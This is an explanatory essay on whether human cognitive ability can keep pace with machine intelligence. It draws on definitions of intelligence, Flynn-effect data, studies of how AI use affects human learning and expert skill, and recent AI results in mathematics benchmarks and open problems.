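# Whether human intelligence can keep ahead of machine intelligence

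## What would it mean for humans to keep ahead of machines?

The question of whether machines will outthink people is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) agree. Of those who disagree, some think human ability will rise along with technology, so that people keep their lead or soon regain it, and some think machines will hit a limit at or near the human level.

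People disagree about whether humans can keep ahead of machines partly because they mean different things by "humans" and "machines". One person is thinking of a machine playing chess against a grandmaster, another of a scientist with a good computer, and a third of the whole of civilisation.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

A definition of intelligence that covers both people and machines cannot depend on having a human body or a human schooling. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that does not: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts more than 70 other definitions that Legg and Hutter collected and examined. Their definition includes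 goals because, according to their shorter paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. Because the definition also requires a wide range of environments, a program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else has very little intelligence in this sense.

Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into a formula:

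Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple ones count most.

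Discussions of "superintelligence" usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop that proviso, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge keeps it when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also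 thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave "superintelligence" its modern sense, defining it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area. Wisdom and skill in dealing with other people count, as well as originality in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it would be conscious.

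### Three comparisons

Good and Bostrom both compare the machine with individual humans. That comparison is fair, but there are two others, and writers constantly switch among the three.

Whether machines are ahead of humans at long multiplication depends on which humans are being compared. A pocket calculator beats an unaided person, who works with the brain alone, but not an assisted person, who has a calculator too. Comparing it with humanity as a whole hardly makes sense, because humanity, with its schools, firms and libraries, worked out arithmetic and built the calculator.

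The assisted comparison has a trap in it. A person with a calculator ties with the calculator, but only because the calculator does the multiplying. If people who use AI merely match what the AI does alone, they have kept up in the way a passenger keeps up with a train. To be ahead, the pair has to do better than the machine by itself, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect that it will. (The person does still choose which numbers to multiply. Whether that counts as a lead in ability or only as a kind of ownership is a real question, and it becomes harder as the tasks get longer.)

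Humanity as a whole is hard to compare with machines for a different reason. Bostrom denies that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, because although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects and a single brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, he notes that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A machine could therefore meet his definition by outdoing every individual at nearly everything, yet still get less done than eight billion people with their institutions. Conversely, a very large number of machines, each no cleverer than a competent professional, might outproduce those institutions even if no single machine was superintelligent.

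### A lead now and a lead that lasts

Being ahead today is one thing and staying ahead is another. The simplest way to see the difference is to pretend for a moment that ability is a single number. Suppose people are ahead by a gap G, and machines gain on them by d units a year, where d is the yearly improvement of machines minus the yearly improvement of people. Then machines catch up after

G / d years.

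If d is zero or negative, they never do.

In an invented example, people stand at 100 and machines at 40, so the gap G is 60. Machines improve by 15 a year and people by 3, so the gap shrinks by d = 12 a year and machines draw level after five years. If people improved three times as fast, by 9 a year, d would fall only to 6 and machines would draw level after ten years. People would have to improve by the full 15 a year to avoid being caught, because any slower growth only delays the crossing.

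The same arithmetic applies after machines overtake people. If people again improve by 3 a year and machines hit a ceiling at 145, the machines reach it in year seven, when people stand at 121. People then close the gap of 24 at 3 a year and draw level in year fifteen, after the machines have led for ten years. Without the machine ceiling, or with a human ceiling below 145, people would never catch up, and the machines would have a sustained advantage.

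No one can put real numbers into this, because we lack a suitable scale as well as the data. IQ, the obvious candidate, only places a person relative to a larger group, as Legg and Hutter point out, because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Machines have no fixed group to be compared with, since the spread of their abilities shifts with every advance. A rise in the ability of a whole population also disappears from the scores whenever test makers reset the mean, which makes IQ a poor scale for telling whether people are improving.

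Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure for this reason, but theirs cannot provide the numbers either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is not suited to evaluating real agents directly. There are infinitely many environments, and no general procedure can compute K. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) to justify giving simple environments more weight.

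The weights given to different environments can decide who is ahead. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 at writing software and 0.3 at running a household, while a person scores 0.5 and 0.7. If these were the only two environments and software had 70% of the weight, the machine would be ahead, 0.72 to 0.56. If the household had 70% instead, the person would be ahead, 0.64 to 0.48, even though neither of them had changed.

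Whether machines are gaining on people can even depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a machine's score goes from 10 to 20 while people's scores go from 100 to 115. The human lead has grown from 90 points to 95, but the ratio of human to machine scores has fallen from ten to under six. For a particular task there is often a natural scale, such as hours taken, errors made or cost, and G and d then have values. Intelligence in general has no natural scale, so the formula can help keep an argument clear but can't be used to predict dates.

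### The claims that would keep people ahead

Some people who doubt that machines will gain a lasting lead expect human ability to grow too. The futurist Ross Dawson, in *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended*, argues that people are "very clearly not static" and evolve together with their technologies, so it is a mistake to compare exponentially improving machines with a finite human mind. John M. Smart similarly describes a coevolution with tools that began when people first picked up rocks. For the argument to work, human ability has to grow about as fast as machine ability, which is a much stronger requirement than growth alone.

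Dawson also moves between the three comparisons. The view he opposes is about the unaided mind. His evidence is what humanity has achieved over thousands of years, moving from superstition to knowledge of subatomic particles and the structure of the cosmos. His conclusion, that the future belongs to "Humans + AI", is about assisted people. He grants that keeping pace may require brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, and he quotes his own 2002 book: "If machines take over the world, we will be those machines." If humans become the machines, it is no longer obvious that the claim is about humans keeping ahead of them.

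Others hold that machines cannot do what minds do at all. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) cites the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thinking. In terms of the sum, machines on this view have a ceiling somewhere below 100, however fast they approach it.

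One can also accept that machines will match people but deny that intelligence can go much higher. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Dawson quotes at length, holds that people are "universal explainers". If a mind surpassed ours only in speed and memory, Deutsch says, computers could make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. A mind that surpassed ours in some further way would mean that the world is not explicable, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports a less sweeping objection from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, that talk of an exponential increase in intelligence has no basis because intelligence has no metric. This is a fair objection to many forecasts, and it applies equally to the claim that humans will stay ahead.

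The last claim is that machines may pull ahead, but that their lead would be small, slow to matter, or temporary. This is the most modest of the claims and probably the hardest to dismiss by reasoning alone. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the writer Magnus Vinding, who thinks it highly unlikely that a single machine could become more powerful than the whole of human-machine civilisation, and the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, who expects that a superhuman machine would have to go through the same slow process of discovery that people do. Vinding is talking about humanity as a whole, so a machine that beat every individual would not refute him.

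Chalmers breaks the argument for superintelligence into three steps, which help show where these people disagree with Good. First there will be AI at least as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and then AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Lucas denies that machines will reach the human level. Deutsch can accept that they will, and even that they will go somewhat beyond it, but his view rules out the third step. Hawkins disputes how quickly one step follows another. Dawson need not dispute any of the steps, because they describe only what machines do, and he is interested in how far people will have advanced in the meantime.

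### Why it matters, and how surveys of scepticism treat it

Many arguments that AI could end in catastrophe assume machines that outthink the people overseeing them. Overseers can catch a bad plan if they can follow the machine's reasoning, but otherwise they have to trust the machine, which is the situation Good's proviso was about. Because overseers will have tools, including other AI systems, the most relevant comparison is between machines and assisted people. If assisted people could be sure of keeping ahead, these arguments would lose their main premise. Other dangers would remain. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, notes that software with less than human general intelligence is already hazardous in narrow domains such as crime and armed conflict.

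Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts the reasons people give for not worrying about AI into six classes. "Superintelligence is Impossible" appears among thirteen technical objections, next to "Self-Improvement is Impossible". The 2023 survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy covers the same ground at greater length and discusses the claim under the heading "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion". Neither survey has a separate class for the idea that people will grow along with machines. The 2021 survey includes it, as "Can't we just merge with the machines?", in a list of flawed proposals for making AI safe, which it takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

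Both surveys argue against the sceptics they catalogue. The later one sorts claims by the kind of mistake it attributes to each sceptic, so a claim's category is not evidence that the claim is false. Their main reply to the claim that superintelligence is impossible is that even a tiny chance of it, multiplied by what is at stake, justifies concern. That is a reason to prepare, but it is not evidence about whether superintelligence is possible or whether people can keep ahead of machines.

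Yampolskiy has a better reply to people who say that computation and software have fundamental limits. He writes that such limits do not help if they lie above human capabilities. Almost everyone agrees that there is a ceiling somewhere. In the made-up calculation above, people regained their lead after ten years with a ceiling of 145, but would have stayed behind for three centuries with a ceiling of 1,000.

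## Is human cognitive ability growing, and does technology raise it?

Whether people can keep ahead of machines by improving depends on how fast they improve. The longest record of unaided ability comes from IQ tests. Resetting the tests' mean score hides growth, but researchers have a simple way to recover it.

### A century of rising scores

When psychologists publish an IQ test, they give it to a large, representative sample of people and scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. To see whether people have changed since an earlier edition, researchers also give the old test to the new sample, and the average score is nearly always above 100. This rise from one generation to the next is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it across many countries in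 the 1980s.

The usual estimate is about 0.3 points a year. At that rate the average climbs by one standard deviation in

15 / 0.3 = 50 years.

If IQ scores rise by about 0.3 points a year, a person who is exactly average today would have outscored about 84% of people half a century ago. That is a large change for a population, but it is slow for keeping ahead of machines. In the invented example above, people improved by 3 points a year and machines still caught them in five years. The points in that example are not IQ points, but the real rate is a tenth of the invented one.

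*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering nearly four million people from 1909 to 2013. It estimated that IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 30 points over the whole period. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid ability, which need almost no prior knowledge, such as finding the next number in a series, compared with 0.21 on tests of crystallized ability, such as vocabulary.

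The rise was also uneven. Scores rose by an estimated 0.8 points a decade in the early years, 7.2 from the 1920s to the mid-1930s, 2.1 around the Second World War, 3.0 from then until 1976, and 2.3 afterwards. Crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987. Even at the fastest of these rates, the average score would take about 21 years to rise by one standard deviation.

### Stalls and reversals

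The rise has since slowed in some rich countries and reversed in others. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. It also cites a later synthesis that found them in 13 countries on several continents.

Some of the best data come from the Nordic armies, which have tested young men for conscription for decades. According to the review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined. Danish scores stagnated in the 1990s and fell from the early 2000s.

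In 2018 the Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared conscripts with their own brothers and found that both the rise in scores and the later fall show up between brothers. A change in the mix of families, because less able parents have more children or because of immigration, therefore can't be the whole explanation for the fall. If it were, younger brothers would on average score the same as older ones. Something in the environment must have changed between one boy's childhood and the next, though we can't tell from the comparison whether it was schooling, reading habits or something else.

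Dworak and colleagues (2023) studied adults in the United States who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning, matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of shapes), and letter and number series, but rose in mentally rotating objects. The participants were volunteers, so part of the change may come from who chose to take the test.

Newer data don't show a steady rise either. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a fall in fluid ability among German students. "Measurement-invariant" means that the test worked the same way for the earlier and later students, so the fall is less likely to be an artefact of the test. But the decade ended with pandemic school closures, so it may be a poor guide to later trends. Results from Austria are more mixed. Among air force pilots and air traffic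 controllers, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found gains on all twelve subtests between 1992 and 2007. Only three subtests had data up to 2016, and over that longer period verbal fluency rose by 0.32 points a year while verbal analogies fell by 0.30.

Not everyone accepts that the reversal is general. Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect* cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues that did not support a general reversal. The falls are mostly in countries that had already gained a great deal, and a poor country with a lot of malnutrition may well have decades of gains ahead. But the people who would have to keep ahead of machines in the most advanced science and engineering come disproportionately from places where the rise has weakened.

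### Did general ability rise, or only test scores?

A gain of 30 points is hard to take at face value because it would mean that the average person of 1909 had an IQ of about 70 by 2013 standards, roughly where doctors today begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. That is implausible given the newspapers people read in 1909.

Psychologists put the question in terms of *g*, or general cognitive ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and *g* stands for whatever the tests have in common. Some tests reflect *g* more strongly than others, and if *g* itself had risen, one would expect those tests to show the largest gains.

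Pietschnig and Voracek found the opposite, with larger gains on the tests they ranked low for *g*, and concluded that the gains did not appear to be in general ability. The result depends on their ranking, which they took from earlier research and which puts crystallized tests highest and fluid tests lowest. Many psychologists, however, regard Raven's matrices, a fluid test, as one of the best single measures of *g*. Some earlier studies linked the gains to *g*, while others found no link or a negative one.

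*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that in Austria between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations among abilities weakened. People seem to have become more specialised, improving more at some tasks than at others. Guessing also contributes a little to the rise in scores. On multiple-choice tests, someone who guesses at the hard questions scores higher than someone who leaves them blank, and Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which people had become more willing to guess. They think guessing explains only part of the rise, which began before multiple-choice tests were common.

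The same doubts apply to the reversals. The Nordic review cites researchers who blame the Norwegian fall partly on outdated vocabulary tests and people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. It also cites a recent study that attributes changes in Norwegian scores to shifts in the test's properties and to specialisation. If losing old-fashioned vocabulary doesn't make people less intelligent, getting better at spotting patterns may not make them more so. I think people did become better at particular kinds of thinking, especially abstract puzzles, but the evidence for a large rise in general ability is weak.

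### What drove the gains

Most of the proposed causes can work only once. Better nutrition helps until children are well fed. Pietschnig and Voracek cite research attributing four or five points of the American gain since the 1970s to the removal of lead from petrol and paint, which cannot be repeated. Schooling clearly played a part, though they doubt that it explains the large gains on fluid tests. Countries where most young people already study into their twenties have little room to add more years.

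Pietschnig and Voracek do not rule out technology as another cause of the gains, but it can hardly be the main one. Television, computers and video games might train people to analyse what they see, which would fit the large gains on fluid tests. But the fastest gains came in the 1920s and 1930s, before most homes had such devices, and children in rural Kenya, who had little access to them, gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998. Expert video game players also did no better than other people on Raven's matrices.

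Genetic evolution is far too slow to help. A standard formula in genetics gives the change in a trait from one generation to the next:

R = h² · S

S is how far parents stand above the population average, counting each parent once per child, and h² is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on genetically. Suppose that S is one IQ point and h² is 0.5. The next generation then gains half a point, so a gain of 15 points takes 30 generations, or about 750 years. In several modern populations the better educated have fewer children, so S may even be negative. Marriage between people from formerly isolated groups can act faster, but Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that it could add only about three points in 50 years under ideal conditions. (Deliberate genetic selection is a different matter, with a different speed.)

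### Go players after AlphaGo

IQ records mostly predate modern AI, which might improve human cognitive ability more than television did. Testing this requires assessing people without AI after they have used it, because a good score achieved with AI may reflect only the AI's ability.

The most striking gain is in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, who later said it had made him realise "that I must study Go more". Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the best move the program could find, and rated the human move higher the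 smaller the gap between the two.

The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. To test whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves, Shin and colleagues looked at the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before by move 21, so players could have relied little on memory. Players also replied better when an opponent had just made a move the machine would not have chosen.

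Players also made novel moves more often and got better at them. Before the machines arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than familiar ones. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

The study has no control group of professionals who never saw the programs, but the timing of the improvement, after such a long flat stretch, makes another cause unlikely. The professionals' unaided ability really did improve, but their moves still fall short of the standard, which is KataGo's best move.

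### Students after the AI is gone

Go professionals spend their lives studying the game and know they will have to play without help. Most people who use AI are in a different position, and the results for them are much less consistent.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. The trial ran over four ninety-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students who used an ordinary chat window had practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI. Students who used a version with instructions designed to protect learning had grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did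 17% worse than those who had never had it. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but its users did only about as well as students who had never had AI, which suggests that grades earned with AI help are a poor measure of learning.

Even a few minutes of AI help can reduce how well people then perform without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. However, that experiment excluded weak participants based on their practice scores, which AI help could have inflated. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.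 This second result is more reliable and shows a modest loss. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so some of the loss may reflect lower effort, which the study was partly designed to measure. The AI group also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the second that difference was too small to rule out chance.

Other trials find gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test had five questions, so the first gain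 amounts to about a third of a question per student. Some students admitted breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding them reduces the gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

AI does best when it acts as a tutor. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Those with human tutors improved about as much. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that British school students with an AI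 science tutor scored 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual, though nearly a third of the students dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without AI.

Northcutt and colleagues connect their result to a much larger idea, which they call "recursive human self-improvement". It has three conditions: the technology improves people, improved people use it better, and better use brings further gains. This is close to what the claim that humans will keep pace requires. Their study tests only the first condition. Even if all three hold, the process need not run away. Suppose the first round of improvement is worth 6 points and each later round is worth half as much as the one before. The total is then

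6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 points,

however many rounds there are. Growth continues without limit only if the rounds do not shrink in this way, and no one has measured whether they do.

Cheap tutoring could still do a great deal of good. One AI tutor matched human results at about a nine-hundredth of the cost per point gained, so children whose parents can't afford a tutor might get one. That would mostly bring more people up to a level that good teaching could already reach. Northcutt and colleagues excluded students who scored above 24 out of 27 at the start, because the test left them no room to improve, so the study can't show whether AI raises the best human performance. The tutors were also improving. Between May and September 2026, successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash went from 76% to 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks.

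Few studies follow people for longer than a week, and those that do are not reassuring. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. That study had no random assignment, but it captured how students behave outside an experiment.

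### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI for some examinations in late 2021. It compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

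The doctors may not have lost that much skill in three months, because the patients in the two periods were different. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's benefit in earlier trials may have come partly from a decline in the unaided examinations. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences between the patients, but could not adjust for all of them.

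A Norwegian trial with a better design found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared after adjustment for differences among patients. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish study found, although the two studies counted different things.

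The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Deskilling in medicine is a reasonable worry, but the one study supporting it is weak, and a somewhat stronger study contradicts it.

### When practice with AI teaches

The apparent contradiction between the student trials is explained by whether students did the thinking themselves or left it to the AI. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group that never had AI. Contractor and Reyes found a similar difference. Students who had the AI write for them handed in much better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Students who had used it to explain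 things kept most of their gain on the test.

Contractor and Reyes offer a simple model of why AI can either help or hurt learning. A student learns by reading and by writing. An AI that explains things helps her learn more from each minute of reading, which gives her reason to read more. An AI that writes the essay takes away one of the rewards for understanding the subject, because the essay will be good whether or not she understands it. She then puts less effort into both reading and writing. The same tool does both, so whether a student learns more or less depends on which effect is larger.

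These comparisons need care because people chose how to use the AI. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Both groups had done the practice problems without AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who declines an easy answer. A similar difference between people could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also compares people who chose whether to ask for AI help, this time with logic puzzles. Those who asked later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who did not. The trial by Bastani and colleagues is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned students to either the ordinary chat window or the tutor.

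Prior skill also seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. They also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did worse on a test taken without AI. An expert can see why a suggestion is good and remember the reason. But experience can't be the only factor, since *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found modest gains among people with less education after the AI was removed, and no sign of harm in either the less or the more educated group.

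People are also poor judges of what they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI help tended to do worse at it alone. Yet after playing alone, those who had used AI rated their own success higher than people who had never had help. Only people who had often thought aloud while working with the AI clearly played better alone. The feeling that AI is making you sharper is therefore weak evidence that it is.

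### Knowledge that accumulates

The best case for human growth is that accumulated knowledge lets people do more with the same brains. A child who has learned decimal numerals can do sums in her head that would have troubled an educated Roman, and an undergraduate who knows calculus can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians of antiquity. Each generation inherits the discoveries of the last and adds its own. Dawson's undisputed evidence, the progress from superstition to subatomic particles, is of this kind.

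Some of this growth is in unaided ability, because a person who understands controlled experiments or probability can apply that knowledge without any tool. The Flynn effect may be largely growth of this kind, which would fit both its environmental causes and the weak evidence for a rise in *g*. The rest of what humanity knows is in books, instruments and other people's heads, where it adds to assisted ability or to the ability of humanity as a whole.

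Knowledge does not accumulate automatically, however. Professional Go barely improved in 66 years, despite full records of past games, strong rivalries and players who did little else. This surprised Shin and colleagues, who cite research showing that even experts pass over better options when a familiar one has worked for others. Go players broke this habit only with the help of a machine. Technology raised human ability in this case, but people who improve by studying a stronger player are following that player, at least until they overtake it.

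Every child also has to learn from the beginning, and time for study is limited. As knowledge grows, people must either study for longer or each master a smaller part of it. Specialisation allows humanity to keep advancing in physics, for example, even though no physicist knows all of it. It does much less for the individual mind, which is what Good and Bostrom compared with the machine.

An ordinary brain can do more by drawing on accumulated knowledge, but this doesn't show that the brain itself is getting faster, holding more or learning more quickly. Language models learn from the same books and papers as people, so a discovery that one person publishes can improve what both can do. If it adds the same amount to each, the gap between them stays the same.

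## Where have machines overtaken people, and where do people still lead?

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century. Machines' scores on some tests have risen from almost zero to almost perfect in about a year, so any claim about who is ahead needs a date.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in November 2024, when the best models had nearly mastered the older mathematics tests. Epoch AI added the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each author did a small research project, often lasting weeks, and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the best model scored about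 5% at the launch, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Between them, AI models solved all the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems within fourteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro got 13% right, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for that model. The score covers the 41 problems, out of the current 43, that Epoch AI keeps private, so Astra missed one. It also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved.

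Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the organisation corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. But even if the best model at the launch had earned all its points on the 31 sound problems, it would have scored only about 8% on them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 private problems. This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

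FrontierMath has no human baseline score. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. Since the topics range from number theory to topology, probably no mathematician could solve nearly all of Tier 4 alone. Astra is therefore very likely ahead of any individual on this test, but people had already solved every problem in it. Only open problems can show whether machines can go beyond humanity as a whole.

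AI settled several of these in autumn 2026. OpenAI announced two results about gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions two more famous results. OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the primes that dates from 1859.

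Announcements of this kind leave out most of the failures. When OpenAI said in August that Astra had solved ten major open problems, its researcher Noam Brown added that the company had tried others without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (*FrontierMath Erdős*). Each system had to work alone, on a budget of $300 per problem, and produce a proof that a computer could check. Astra solved two, or 3%. That is far below 97.6%, but no person had solved any of the 68, and Bloom had picked them partly for their difficulty.

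First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used more ordinary problems. In October it gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages, and allowed each system 24 hours without human input. Thirty experts graded the answers. Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, which runs Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888. The experts were less happy with the writing. They thought only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores.

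In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI was now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists. Landymore (2026) treats this as marketing in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter*. Altman's claim is now defensible for solving well-posed mathematical problems. But scientists also choose which questions are worth asking and run laboratory experiments, and none of these results measures how well AI does either.

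### Games without instructions

FrontierMath requires a lot of knowledge, which gives an advantage to a model trained on most of the mathematical literature. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test that requires very little knowledge. The test consists of small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few controls and no instructions, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike any existing game.

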